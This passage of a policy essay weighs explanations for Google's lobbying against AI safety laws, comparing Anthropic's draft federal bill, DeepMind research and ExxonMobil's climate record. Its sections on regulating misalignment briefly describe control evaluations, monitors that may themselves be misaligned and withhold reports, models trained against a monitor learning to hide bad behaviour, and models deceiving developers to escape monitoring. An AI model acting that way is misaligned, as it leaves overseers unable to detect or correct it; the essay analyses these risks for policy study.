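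Much of this happened before ChatGPT's release. The European Parliament was already debating general-purpose AI in the summer of 2022. Member states' governments agreed on their own version of the law within days of the release. Their version applied some of the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems but left the hard questions for the Commission to settle later. Companies could hardly have organised an intense campaign over that text in a week.

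Google very likely took part in the campaign, but how large a part is less clear. Corporate Europe Observatory's *The lobbying ghost in the machine* (2023) draws on documents that the group obtained, and names Google and Microsoft among the main developers of general-purpose systems. It also reports that Google described itself to Commission officials, in private meetings, as an "AI first company". It contains less about what Google itself requested on general-purpose models. DataEthics.eu's *US Big Tech Lobbied Against Generative AI as High Risk* singles out Google and Microsoft as the companies whose lobbying probably won lighter treatment, but that article summarises the Observatory's report, so it is not independent evidence. The Observatory campaigns against corporate lobbying, which presumably influences how it reads such documents.

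Lobbying in 2021 and 2022 can't have been a response to ChatGPT, so the race did not create Google's resistance to AI rules. The race may have begun earlier, perhaps in 2019, when Microsoft invested a billion dollars in OpenAI, and Google may have seen the threat coming. But the earlier we date the race, the harder it is to distinguish rivalry from the ordinary interests of a company that sells AI. The more defensible claim is that the race may have strengthened a preference Google already had.

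### What changed after November 2022

Google did change in some ways. The New York Times reported in December 2022 that Google's managers had declared a "code red" over ChatGPT and moved staff onto new AI products. In April 2023 Google merged Google Brain with DeepMind, which Pichai said would speed up its progress. Two years later the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish, with a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Researchers told the newspaper that DeepMind was most reluctant to release findings that would help competitors or make Gemini look bad.

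This is good evidence that rivalry changed how Google builds AI and how much it shares, but only indirect evidence of Google's view of laws. The publication rules are the most relevant part, since a company that has become protective of its findings has more reason to dislike mandatory disclosure. But Shah and colleagues' paper on severe harm came out in the same month as the Financial Times report, so the new rules evidently did not stop DeepMind from publishing about danger in general. Unflattering results about a particular product are more commercially sensitive, though, and SB 53 requires developers to report on particular models.

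Lobbying in Brussels grew. Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act* calculates that corporate interests accounted for 56 percent of the meetings that members of the European Parliament held on AI between 2019 and 2022, and 66 percent in 2023. For senior Commission officials, the 2023 figure was 86 percent. Pichai met three commissioners in one day.

However, ChatGPT changed the legislative agenda at the same time as the market. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, which is critical of the industry, notes that the launch put the regulation of general-purpose AI "squarely on the political agenda". A company whose motives had not changed would still have lobbied more in 2023 because there was more to lobby about. The percentages also cover all corporate interests, not just Google's.

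Google's spending in California is just as hard to interpret. In 2024 the company spent more on lobbying there than in the previous twenty years combined, according to The Markup's *Google wasn't against this privacy bill, officially*. The money went towards fighting AI regulation, but also towards fighting a requirement to fund local news and a privacy bill for web browsers, which have little to do with OpenAI.

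Comparing what Google wanted on the same subject before and after ChatGPT's release is more informative. In October 2023, as the EU institutions negotiated the final text of the AI Act, Google's *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI* (2023) recommended that they reject a proposed tier of obligations for "general purpose systems at scale". Google warned against overlapping layers of strict rules and doubted that the proposed thresholds were good measures of risk, given how young the research was. That last argument fits the research explanation at least as well as the commercial one. The request was more pointed than the industry's earlier push to put the burden on deployers, but both would have spared the companies that build the largest models regulatory obligations. The comparison shows little sign of a sharp change in Google's position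 after November 2022.

### The promise about weapons

Google's clearest reversal after ChatGPT was to drop limits it had set for itself. In 2018, after employees protested against a military contract, Google published AI Principles that ruled out weapons whose main purpose is to injure people, as well as surveillance that violates international norms. In 2020, when Google asked the Commission to let companies assess some of their own systems, it pointed to these principles and to its internal reviews. In February 2025, Hassabis co-wrote a post announcing a new version of the principles without the exclusions. He has since defended the change by saying that the world has become more dangerous and that Google needs to work with governments.

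In February 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic accept any lawful use of its models. Anthropic refused, to keep its bans on mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and OpenAI signed its own deal. Google followed in late April with a classified contract that allows any lawful government purpose. According to press reports, the contract says that the system should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but it gives Google no veto over the government's lawful decisions.

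A research scientist who resigned from Google DeepMind over the contract later published an account of trying to prevent it. He organised a petition to Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, and about 250 colleagues signed it. He also sent Hassabis a 25-page proposal for contract terms and an internal review body. Hassabis told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it, but by his account, he never received an evaluation. Meanwhile, senior managers had assured him that Google would not sign such a deal.

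This is one person's version, and it depends partly on private conversations that outsiders can't check. In Google's favour, it also includes evidence that the company's reviews still stop some projects. After an internal ethics review, Google withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build software for drone swarms, even though its entry had advanced.

Rivalry plausibly explains the rest. Once OpenAI had agreed, refusing would have left the business to a competitor. But the Pentagon had punished Anthropic for refusing by declaring it a supply chain risk, and Google may have feared similar treatment more than it wanted the revenue. The timing fits both motives, as well as the reason Hassabis gave.

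The episode is better evidence about self-regulation than about the race. Google had offered its principles as a reason to trust companies to assess themselves. It then dropped the most specific of them without breaking any rule, because only Google could enforce them. The researcher's account is also rare direct evidence for the kind of decoupling that Meyer and Rowan describe. A proposal from the research side reached the policy side and seems to have stalled there, though it concerned a contract, not a law.

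### Privacy and chatbots

The subject of a law can help us distinguish Google's standing commercial interest from the research explanation. If Google acts the same way when misalignment is not at issue, we don't need a special belief about misalignment to explain its conduct. Dates can't separate the two explanations, because Google might also have doubted in 2020 that anyone understood AI well enough to regulate it.

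California's Assembly Bill 566, which became law in October 2025, requires web browsers to offer a setting that automatically tells websites not to share a user's personal information with third parties. Google makes the most widely used browser, Chrome, and earns much of its money from advertising that relies on such information. Google took no official position on the bill. But The Markup found that in April 2025 the company emailed small business owners, including one in Rhode Island, warning that the bill would make it harder for them to reach customers with online ads and asking them to sign a petition against it.

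The petition came from the Connected Commerce Council, a lobbying group that Google and Amazon help fund, and did not carry Google's name. The bill's author, Josh Lowenthal, did not know that Google was sending the emails until a reporter asked him about them. Google had used the same tactic in 2024 against an earlier version of the bill, which Newsom vetoed. Newsom said he vetoed it because developers should settle design questions for mobile devices before regulators do, so we can't assume that the emails led to the veto. Lowenthal's bill passed after he delayed its effective date until 2027 and added liability protections for browser companies. He mentioned only "colleagues and stakeholders" when asked who had wanted those changes.

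In 2025 Google registered to lobby on 17 California bills and publicly stated its position on only one. If Google is publicly silent about nearly every bill, including ones it is working to defeat, its silence on SB 53 is almost no evidence of whether it liked the bill.

The case also gives some support to treating trade groups' positions as Google's. In 2025 Google reported paying the California Chamber of Commerce almost $100,000 and TechNet $2,500 to lobby. Both groups opposed AB 566, and both signed the joint letter seeking changes to SB 53. But the disclosures do not tie the payments to either bill, and $2,500 is a small sum for Google.

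Google's behaviour on chatbots was more accommodating. In early 2026 legislators in Colorado, Hawaii, Arizona, Georgia, Nebraska and Idaho took up bills on chatbot safety that closely resemble a law Oregon passed in March. The bills typically require a chatbot to remind users that it isn't human and to avoid prompting suicidal thoughts, with extra protections for children. Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* found three differences from Oregon's version that help companies:

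- Five of the six bills exempt chatbots that sit inside another service, which could cover some of Google's and Meta's.
- The bills limit lawsuits by users. In the strictest ones, only the state's attorney general can enforce the law.
- Companies owe the extra duties to children only in narrow circumstances. In Hawaii, for instance, they must actually know or be reasonably certain that the user is a minor.

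Google supported the bills in Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona, and one of its representatives proposed changes to the text at a hearing in Hawaii. A vice president of Chamber of Progress, a trade group that counts Google as a member, told Transformer that he had not seen a model bill but that Google had been "consistent on what they want to see" when it worked with lawmakers on individual provisions. Google therefore probably tried to shape the text of several of these bills, not just Hawaii's. It is unproven that Google wrote the exemptions, since neither the company nor the bills' sponsors answered questions about them.

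Google had its own reasons to care about liability. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbot Developers Brace for Impending Wave of State Regulation* reports that Google and Character.AI, a start-up whose founders Google had rehired, settled lawsuits over chatbots in January 2026. A law that only an attorney general can enforce would give users fewer ways to bring such lawsuits.

The bills had mixed success. Twelve states enacted laws on companion chatbots in the first half of 2026, according to MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026). The governor of Arizona vetoed the bill that Google had supported there, but Hawaii's became law. Tech Policy Press' *What 12 State Companion Bot Laws Demand of AI Providers* points out that Hawaii's law, unlike the others, has no exception for chatbots that serve business purposes or other narrow functions, so Google's support evidently didn't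 secure every exemption that a company might want.

Google's trade groups do not always share its positions. While Google was backing the Hawaii bill, Chamber of Progress was criticising the provisions on minors, arguing that they could push companies to check users' ages or collect too much data. The group's opposition to SB 53 might not have reflected Google's position either.

Google's responses to AB 566 and the chatbot bills show that it resists or tries to narrow laws that threaten its revenue, even when those laws don't depend on progress in alignment research. The commercial motive is therefore real, and it could explain Google's opposition to SB 1047 without the research explanation. This is an argument from simplicity, so it does not rule out a sincere scientific motive as well.

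The bills are hard to compare because they threatened Google to different degrees. AB 566 threatened the data behind Google's main source of income, while SB 53, with its maximum penalty of $1 million, threatened very little. A company that cared only about costs would have fought SB 1047 much harder than SB 53, because SB 1047 could have delayed a model's release and exposed the developer to lawsuits. As far as the public record shows, Google did fight SB 1047 much harder. But a company that thought SB 1047 was badly designed and SB 53 was tolerable would be expected to do the same.

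### Why Anthropic acted differently

Anthropic is in the same race as Google, yet it endorsed SB 53. If rivalry alone determined what AI companies say about safety laws, the two companies should have behaved alike, so something else must matter as well.

An obvious possible explanation is that Anthropic and Google each followed their commercial interests, which differ. Anthropic mostly sells access to its models, and part of its appeal to customers and recruits is its reputation as the careful lab, so endorsing a safety bill is good advertising. Google earns most of its money from ads, and few people choose a search engine based on its owner's views on catastrophic risk. Google also has many more products that a broad AI law might affect.

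That may well be right, but if endorsing a law and ignoring it both count as evidence of self-interest, the commercial explanation predicts nothing. To test it, we have to specify beforehand which rules would benefit which companies.

In 1983 Steven Salop and David Scheffman described "raising rivals' costs," in which a company can profit from a cost that falls on its whole industry, as long as the cost hurts its competitors more. Rules with fixed costs can have this effect. Suppose writing safety reports and hiring auditors costs every developer a hypothetical $10 million a year. That is about 0.003 percent of Alphabet's 2024 revenue of roughly $350 billion, but 2 percent of revenue for a developer at SB 53's $500 million threshold. If the rule drives some smaller developers out of the market, Alphabet could gain more than the $10 million it spends.

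On this theory, Google should favor elaborate requirements, especially ones that exempt nobody. The record only partly fits. The trade groups gave a safety reason for objecting to SB 53's exemption of small developers, but a large company seeking a competitive advantage would have made the same complaint. Google's opposition to SB 1047 fits the theory badly, because Google could have paid for the bill's audits and safety protocols more easily than almost any other developer.

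The exemption in the chatbot bills fits this explanation better. It would spare a chatbot inside a larger service, while the rules would still apply in full to a company whose only product is a chatbot. Google's support for bills containing that exemption is suggestive. A documented request from Google for the exemption would be much stronger evidence, because a company mainly worried about overregulation would have no particular reason to leave its rivals covered.

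The comparison between the two companies became less clear on 16 October 2026, when Politico reported that Anthropic had been showing members of Congress a confidential draft of a federal bill on frontier AI. According to Reuters' summary, *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026), the draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Anthropic confirmed the draft and said it reflected proposals the company had promoted since June, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

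Under the draft, independent evaluators would periodically examine each frontier developer and its models. They would have 72 hours after finishing an assessment to tell the Commerce Department about any imminent risk of the listed kinds. Developers could pay their own evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the results.

*Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026) reported that the leak put Anthropic on the defensive. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) gave the most detailed criticism, comparing the draft with the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Obernolte and Trahan had introduced in July. Both bills would require outside evaluators and override state laws on frontier AI such as SB 53. But under Anthropic's draft, the evaluators could certify themselves, and the Commerce Department could never set standards for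 them. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI predicted that the evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits.

Under the draft, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to block a model. The court would not have to defer to the department or the evaluators, and it would have to consider how an order might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft did not require the court to consider the harm of leaving a dangerous model on the market. The draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin concluded that the draft would probably make it harder than it is now to get a court order against a frontier model.

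To Hashim, this looked like Anthropic putting its business interests ahead of its concern for safety. If so, the draft supports the commercial explanation, because it suggests that Anthropic found it easy to endorse SB 53, which mostly requires transparency. When Anthropic drafted a law that would let the government stop a release, it included many obstacles to doing so.

There are more charitable readings. The draft goes beyond SB 53 by requiring independent evaluations, and Hashim himself prefers it to the FRONTIER Act on security, containment failures and the risks of automating AI research. He also thinks Anthropic was protecting itself from an executive branch that had treated it capriciously. That motive is also self-interested, but it differs from wanting revenue, and a company could have it while caring a great deal about safety. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs,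 Anthony Cimino, conceded that the language on preemption was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

Google and Anthropic now look most alike on preemption. They have different businesses and reputations, and they took different public positions on California's bills, but by late 2026 both had asked Washington to override state laws on frontier AI. Anthropic had argued against preemption for part of 2025, though it already preferred federal rules for frontier models, and its draft would at least replace the state laws it overrides with a federal rule. The standing-interest version predicts that both companies would want preemption, since a company that sells its models across the country would rather follow one set of rules than fifty, whoever is ahead in the race.

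## Explanation two: misalignment as a problem for research, not regulation

Google's conduct on browsers and chatbots shows that it protects its revenue, but it could also have a sound scientific reason to resist rules on misalignment. In its strongest form, the argument runs as follows:

1. Nobody has an agreed way to measure whether a model is misaligned.
2. The methods for preventing misalignment change too quickly to write into law.
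3. A rule written now could reward the wrong method, or reassure people about a model that is in fact dangerous.
4. For now, then, governments should fund research and testing capacity, and regulate harmful uses of AI.

Kent Walker, president of global affairs at Google and Alphabet, has made parts of this argument in public. In *7 principles for getting AI regulation right* (Walker, 2024), published while California was debating SB 1047, he wanted regulators to focus on what AI systems produce instead of "trying to manage fast-evolving computer science". He also wanted a centre of technical expertise, at an agency such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology, to help existing regulators. On the podcast *Scaling Laws* (Frazier and Walker, 2026), he said of the most advanced models, "We don't have consensus on what the standard should be."

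Critics of SB 1047 outside Google made similar arguments. NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024) complained that the bill "regulates model development instead of misuse". Representative Zoe Lofgren told Senator Wiener, in a letter on the House Science Committee Democrats' website, that much of the bill lacked "a sound evidentiary basis". None of these sources makes the whole argument, and Walker's principles don't mention misalignment, so the four steps are partly a reconstruction of what Google might think if it is sincere.

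### Measuring misalignment

DeepMind's own researchers support the claim about measurement. Shah and colleagues discuss four ways a developer might argue that a model is not dangerously misaligned. The simplest is to test the model's capabilities and show that it could not cause severe harm even if it tried. In April 2025, they thought this argument suited the models of the time but might soon stop applying.

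A developer could instead argue that it would notice a harmful action in time to stop it, or that training gave the model the right goals, though it is unclear how to show that the training covered enough of the situations in which the model will be used. The most ambitious option is to understand the finished model's inner workings well enough to certify that its outputs are safe. Shah and colleagues write that the field is "currently far from any such safety case".

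So no regulator could sensibly demand proof that a model is aligned. But the argument that a developer would notice harmful actions doesn't require such proof. In a control evaluation, a red team prompts or retrains a model to attempt a harmless stand-in for a serious harm, and the developer checks whether its monitoring and access limits stop the attempt. This tests the safeguards, so the developer doesn't need to know the model's real goals.

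Control evaluations can also fail, because the monitor is often another AI system that may itself be misaligned and not report what it detects. Still, a law could require developers to run these evaluations and publish the results long before anyone can measure alignment. The lack of a measurement rules out a legal standard of "no misaligned models", but the argument needs it to rule out regulating misalignment at all.

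### Rules that age badly or backfire

Walker argues that a law may stay in force for years while models advance every few months. This fits with how Shah and colleagues describe their approach to safety, which they call exploratory and expect to change. A legislature would be unwise to require a method that its inventors expect to replace.

However, neither California bill required developers to use a particular method. Under SB 53, developers write their own safety frameworks and can revise them. A legislature can also leave the details to a body that updates them. In June 2026, Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* suggested such a body, funded by the industry and supervised by the federal government. The pace of change is therefore a good reason to write flexible laws rather than no laws.

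The worry about rewarding the wrong method is more serious, and the DeepMind paper has a good example. Suppose a law required developers to show that an automated monitor rarely flags their model's behaviour. The easiest way to comply would be to train the model until the monitor stopped flagging its behaviour. Shah and colleagues warn that using a monitor as a training signal could lead a model to hide its bad behaviour instead of dropping it. The developer would then pass the test even though the model had become harder to supervise.

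Benchmarks raise a similar problem. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) cites a study by Ren and colleagues, which found that many tests of whether AI systems are harmless mostly measured a model's general capability. A law requiring high scores on those tests would have rewarded developers for building more powerful models.

A rule could also reduce one danger while increasing another. A model that reliably does what its user wants will do so for a malicious user too. For this reason, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. But they also think that model robustness, external controls and "especially good governance" seem essential. One can therefore accept that alignment may increase the risk of misuse and still want governments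 to act.

Shah and colleagues' own example of regulation that did more harm than good is less convincing. They point out that deregulating airlines brought large economic benefits without making flying more dangerous. But the United States deregulated fares and routes while keeping its safety rules. If anything, the example suggests that an industry can do well under strict safety regulation when governments leave its business decisions alone.

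These objections count against a law that prescribes a technique or a passing score, but much less against one that requires developers to explain what they are doing and report what goes wrong.

### The trouble with regulating uses

The proposed alternative is to regulate harmful uses. This suits misuse, where there is a person to deter or punish, but it fits misalignment badly. When a system acts against its developer's intent, the user may have done nothing wrong, and a law against harmful uses would give nobody a duty to prevent the harm. It might make somebody liable afterwards, but that would help little if the harm were severe enough.

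Walker wrote in 2024 that progress required "intervention at points of actual harm, not blanket research inhibitors". This resembles what Shah and colleagues call "observe and mitigate", in which developers release a technology in stages, watch for problems and tighten their safeguards. They recommend this approach for most risks, but consider it clearly insufficient for severe harm. They compare such cases to the Manhattan Project, whose scientists worried that a nuclear weapon might ignite the atmosphere and had to rule this out by calculation because they could not safely test it.

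In 2024, Google's policy chief recommended an approach that DeepMind's researchers rejected for severe misalignment in 2025. But Walker was writing about AI regulation in general, nine months before the paper appeared. Google has since moved closer to its researchers' view. Its June 2026 white paper treats frontier models separately from ordinary applications, and Walker (2026), in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*, describes safety standards and voluntary audits for frontier models.

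Opponents of SB 1047 were further from DeepMind's position. The R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047* lists the bill's use of the precautionary principle first among its concerns, whereas Shah and colleagues say severe harm requires precaution.

### The evidence dilemma

In DeepMind's paper, Shah and colleagues acknowledge that developers face an "evidence dilemma", a term they borrow from the International AI Safety Report. A developer that acts early has little evidence to go on, so its measures are more likely to prove unnecessary or even counterproductive, but one that waits for conclusive evidence may not get it until a catastrophe happens.

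They deal with the dilemma by prioritizing risks that could arise from capabilities researchers can already foresee. They want work on these to begin now, and they defer more speculative risks, such as a model whose goals drift as it reasons, or a superintelligence far beyond human ability. They think the speculative risks can wait because AI capabilities have tended to improve without sudden large jumps, so researchers should see the danger coming.

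Misalignment is among the risks that Shah and colleagues want to tackle now, which counts against the idea that DeepMind considers it too poorly understood to act on. But the research explanation can still hold, because the action they have in mind is research and engineering, which a company can begin without waiting for a legislature. They also suggest that better alignment methods would help governments regulate models according to loosely worded specifications, which is a reason to do the research first.

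But Shah and colleagues' reasons for starting early also apply to governments. They find it plausible that AI systems will speed up AI research, leaving very little time to notice new problems and respond. Legislatures are usually slower than laboratories, so if lawmakers wait for the science to be settled and progress then accelerates, they could easily act too late.

When the paper was published, Legg, DeepMind's chief AGI scientist, went further than it did. In Axios' *It's time to start preparing for AGI, Google says*, he called AGI "a very powerful technology" and said that "it can and should be regulated". The word "can" is hard to reconcile with the view that regulation must wait for the research. But Legg did not say when regulation should begin or what it should require, and he did not endorse any bill.

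Legg could say this without committing himself or Google to anything, but it was slightly awkward to say at the time. Shortly before, at the AI summit in Paris, Pichai had said that the biggest risk "could be missing out", and Legg told Axios that safety had become a bad word in some political circles. The awkwardness makes it more likely that Legg meant what he said, but it is weaker evidence of Google's intentions, since he does not run its lobbying.

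### A strong version and a weak one

The research explanation has a strong and a weak version. The strong version is that governments cannot yet usefully regulate misalignment at all. The weak version is that they can usefully require disclosure and testing, but should not yet decide which models are safe enough to release.

Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their AI systems, from process regulation, which limits how they go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive regulation, and a requirement to print nutrition facts is process regulation. They concede that limited scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules. But they argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules, because the less anyone knows about a risk, the more there is to gain from making companies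 look into it.

The table applies the two versions to measures that Google has faced or supported.

| Measure | Strong version | Weak version |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and follow it (SB 53) | Oppose | Accept |
| Report a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring (SB 53) | Oppose | Accept |
| Outside audits of the developer's own safety protocol (SB 1047) | Oppose | Accept |
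| No release while an unreasonable risk of critical harm remains (SB 1047) | Oppose | Oppose |
| Federal preemption of state laws | Support | Support only if a federal disclosure rule replaces them |

SB 53's disclosure duties are compatible with the weak version because they don't require anyone to define alignment or certify that a model is aligned. Amendments to the bill also addressed some of the worries about disclosure. According to the California Assembly analysis of September 2025, they removed the duty to publish risk assessments of models that a developer uses only internally. Developers instead send confidential summaries of these assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The assessments matter for misalignment because a misaligned model that helps with AI research could sabotage that research without ever being released to the public.

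A company that held the weak version would therefore have had little reason to oppose SB 53 and some reason to welcome it, but Google registered no position on the bill. Its opposition to SB 1047 fits both versions, because that bill could have blocked a release. Its support for preemption fits the weak version less well, unless a federal disclosure rule is coming.

The strong version explains Google's support for preemption better, but it conflicts with Legg's statement and with Hassabis's July 2026 essay, which proposes testing models for deception. The main difficulty for the research explanation is that DeepMind's leaders seem to believe the weaker version, which accounts for only part of Google's lobbying.

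### The dispute over evidence-based policy

The weak version has respectable academic support. In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024), Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors, including Fei-Fei Li and the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, argued that "highly committal" policies should require a high standard of evidence for the risks they address. Bommasani and nineteen co-authors wrote on the same theme in *Science* in 2025, according to the bibliography of *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025).

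The 2024 article proposed that researchers first list the ways AI could cause harm, then study the marginal risk of each, meaning the danger that AI adds to what people could already do without it. They would also list the possible policies and work out when each was suitable. The argument for this is that rules that commit a government to a course of action are expensive, and a government acting on guesses may guard against a danger that never arrives while missing one that does. In their book *AI Snake Oil*, Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the more sweeping claim that estimating the probability of a catastrophe from AGI is meaningless, because there are no past cases to calibrate the estimate.

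Casper and colleagues reply that the evidence will not simply accumulate while governments wait, because companies hold much of it and choose what to release. In February 2023, for example, Microsoft launched Bing Chat, a chatbot that sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on their causes, though such a report might have helped other developers. Lawyers also commonly advise companies not to put safety concerns in writing, since the documents could be used against them in court. If Casper and colleagues are right, the lack of evidence may partly result from a lack of rules.

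Waiting is also a poor way to learn about dangers without precedent. Casper and colleagues give the example of the space shuttle Challenger, whose engineers neglected warnings before its tenth launch partly because the first nine had succeeded. They list fifteen rules that would produce evidence without assuming any particular risk, including requirements to register frontier models, have outsiders assess them and protect whistleblowers. By their count, in February 2025 the United States had fully adopted only one of the fifteen, a government AI institute, while the EU had adopted nine.

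They probably underrate the drawbacks. Some laws apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computation. Walker complained to Frazier that this is a bad way to sort models, because small ones are becoming more capable. Casper and colleagues agree that computation is a poor proxy for risk, but consider the harm of giving the wrong company some extra paperwork "practically negligible". That seems right for a registration form, but less obviously right for outside risk assessments, which take time and could give false assurance if the assessors use bad tests.

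More pointedly, they argue that calls for evidence are often a way to delay. In past disputes over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change, they write, industries facing regulation stressed the uncertainties and asked for more research. They print a doctor's 1965 testimony to Congress about tobacco next to a 2024 letter against SB 1047 from Lofgren and other members of Congress, and invite readers to guess which is which. They also report that five of the 2024 article's seventeen authors, including a vice president at Meta, had ties to AI companies that the article did not disclose.

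The undisclosed ties are a good reason to check the argument carefully, but they don't refute it. The resemblance between the letters proves even less, since people also ask for evidence when it is lacking. Lofgren's own letter to Wiener shows what sincerity might look like. She supported SB 1047's protections for whistleblowers and its plan for public computing resources for research, but objected to requirements that she thought had no scientific basis. Someone who wants better evidence before regulating should like the parts of a bill that would produce it, but Google said little about the whistleblower protections.

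### The ExxonMobil comparison

One way to tell sincere doubt from delay is to compare what a company's scientists believed with what the company told everyone else. ExxonMobil is probably the best-documented case. Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023), in *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, searched 32 of its internal documents and 72 scientific publications by its staff. Twelve of these contained a total of sixteen global temperature forecasts, dating from 1977 to 2003. Company scientists produced twelve of the forecasts, mostly with academic colleagues, and took the other four from outside research.

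Supran and colleagues compared the forecasts with the temperatures that followed. They counted a forecast as accurate if statistical uncertainty could explain the gap between predicted and observed warming. By this standard, ten of the sixteen forecasts (63 percent) were accurate. Counting each graph or table as a single forecast raises the figure to ten of twelve (83 percent).

| | ExxonMobil's scientists | Academic and government scientists |
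|---|---|---|
| Average predicted warming per decade | 0.20 °C | 0.19 °C |
| Average skill score | 67% | 69% |
| Stated uncertainty | ±21% | ±16% |

A skill score of 100 percent means a perfect forecast, and zero means one no better than assuming that temperatures would stay the same. ExxonMobil's scientists forecast about as well as anyone else and were about as sure of their results. They never suggested that human-caused warming would not happen. Yet in 2000 the company's chief executive, Lee Raymond, wrote that people lacked "a sufficient scientific understanding of climate change to make reasonable predictions".

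The internal documents were decisive because they showed who knew what. An Exxon scientist briefed the management committee on global warming in 1977, a confidential report with one of the more accurate forecasts circulated widely among managers in 1982, and a 1988 memo set out a public strategy of emphasising uncertainty. From published papers alone, no one could have ruled out that Raymond and his colleagues had never read them or had honestly disagreed. The internal documents are also better evidence of what the company believed than anything it published, because people writing to their own managers weren't trying to impress legislators or customers.

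ExxonMobil also published its science, so the fact that DeepMind publishes its warnings is not enough to show that Google is different. *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)* (Supran and Oreskes, 2017) classified 187 of the company's documents by whether they acknowledged that climate change was real and caused by humans. About 83 percent of the scientific papers and 80 percent of the internal documents did. Among the company's paid opinion pieces in *The New York Times*, only 12 percent did, and 81 percent expressed doubt. When critics accused ExxonMobil of hiding its research, it pointed to its list of published papers. Supran and Oreskes answered that the question was how the company had communicated what it knew.

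The comparison with ExxonMobil also fails for other reasons. ExxonMobil's executives claimed much more uncertainty than its scientists reported. When Walker says there is no consensus on standards for frontier models, he claims no more uncertainty than Shah and colleagues do when they admit nobody can certify alignment. Google also acknowledges misalignment in documents for the general public, such as its annual report, and has not run a campaign of doubt like ExxonMobil's. DeepMind has no numerical forecast of misalignment that anyone could check against events, so outsiders can't show that its scientists knew the answer while its lobbyists pretended not to.

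A milder charge, that Google's spokespeople choose which dangers to talk about, may still be true. In July 2026 Frazier asked Walker about a recent incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, which Frazier described as a loss of control. He asked whether it called for a kill switch or another measure more drastic than an industry-funded body. Walker replied that government agencies should keep testing for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks, but he did not address the loss of control. This was one answer in a friendly interview, so it is weak evidence.

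Someone could test the charge properly by applying the 2017 study's method to Google, classifying DeepMind's papers and Google's submissions to governments by whether they acknowledge misalignment. Even a large difference between the two would not establish what Google's executives believe. That question would require internal documents, and no collection comparable to ExxonMobil's seems to be public.

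### Misuse clauses and misalignment clauses

People outside Google can test the research explanation by checking which clauses Google resists. If Google objects because the science of misalignment is immature, it should resist clauses about misalignment more than clauses about misuse, where the science is further along. Shah and colleagues report that red teams can already measure how hard it is for an outsider to get at a dangerous capability, though they add that relating this to the overall risk needs more research. If Google cared only about cost, it would object to the expensive clauses, whatever danger they addressed.

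The best evidence of Google's own view of a misuse clause is its March 2025 response to the federal AI Action Plan. All Global News' *Google calls for weakened copyright and export rules in AI policy proposal* reports that Google argued developers should not be responsible for misuse of their models, because they often have little visibility into, or control over, how others use them. Google thought the companies deploying a model were better placed to manage the risks, even when they got the model directly from the developer.

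The point about visibility is partly right, particularly when a customer runs a model on its own computers. But Shah and colleagues make the developer responsible for most misuse prevention. Google was resisting a duty in the area where its researchers have the most developed plan. The commercial explanation predicts this resistance, unlike the research explanation.

Google has often said that it wants governments to regulate misuse, but this can mean either punishing people who misuse AI or requiring developers to stop them. NetChoice and its co-signatories seem to have had the first meaning in mind when they complained that SB 1047 regulated development instead. Google, too, has been comfortable with rules on how people use AI, and has objected when the duty falls on the developer. Cost easily explains why Google would draw the line there, whereas doubts about the science of misalignment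 don't.

Trade groups did not distinguish between the two dangers either. When the California Chamber of Commerce asked for a veto of SB 1047, it called the bill's "know your customer" requirements, which address misuse, "industry-killing". In the same sentence it attacked the shutdown requirements, which would matter most for a model that had escaped its developer's control. But these were the Chamber's views, and Google may have minded one set of requirements more than the other.

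A cleaner test would need a document in which Google comments separately on both kinds of clause in the same bill. SB 53 covers both dangers, but Google has not commented on it publicly. In its 2023 paper on the EU's AI Act, Google rejected the proposed tier for large general-purpose models as a whole, and press accounts of its SB 1047 letter describe objections to testing and state oversight in general. The only remaining evidence is one secondhand report of an objection to a misuse duty. That report makes the research explanation somewhat less likely to account for Google's lobbying, but it has no bearing on whether DeepMind's researchers sincerely hold the weak version.

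## Explanation three: leaving binding rules to international bodies

According to the international explanation, Google believes governments should regulate frontier models now but doesn't want California to do it. This explanation rests on three premises. The first is that dangerous models can do harm across borders, so one country's rules can't contain them. The second is that a rule that binds only some developers gives an advantage to the rest, who may be less careful. The third is that state and national rules get in the way of an international system instead of preparing for one.

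DeepMind researchers have published defenses of versions of the first two premises. Their work gives much less support to the third, which Google needs to justify fighting a state law.

### From a 2023 paper to the G7

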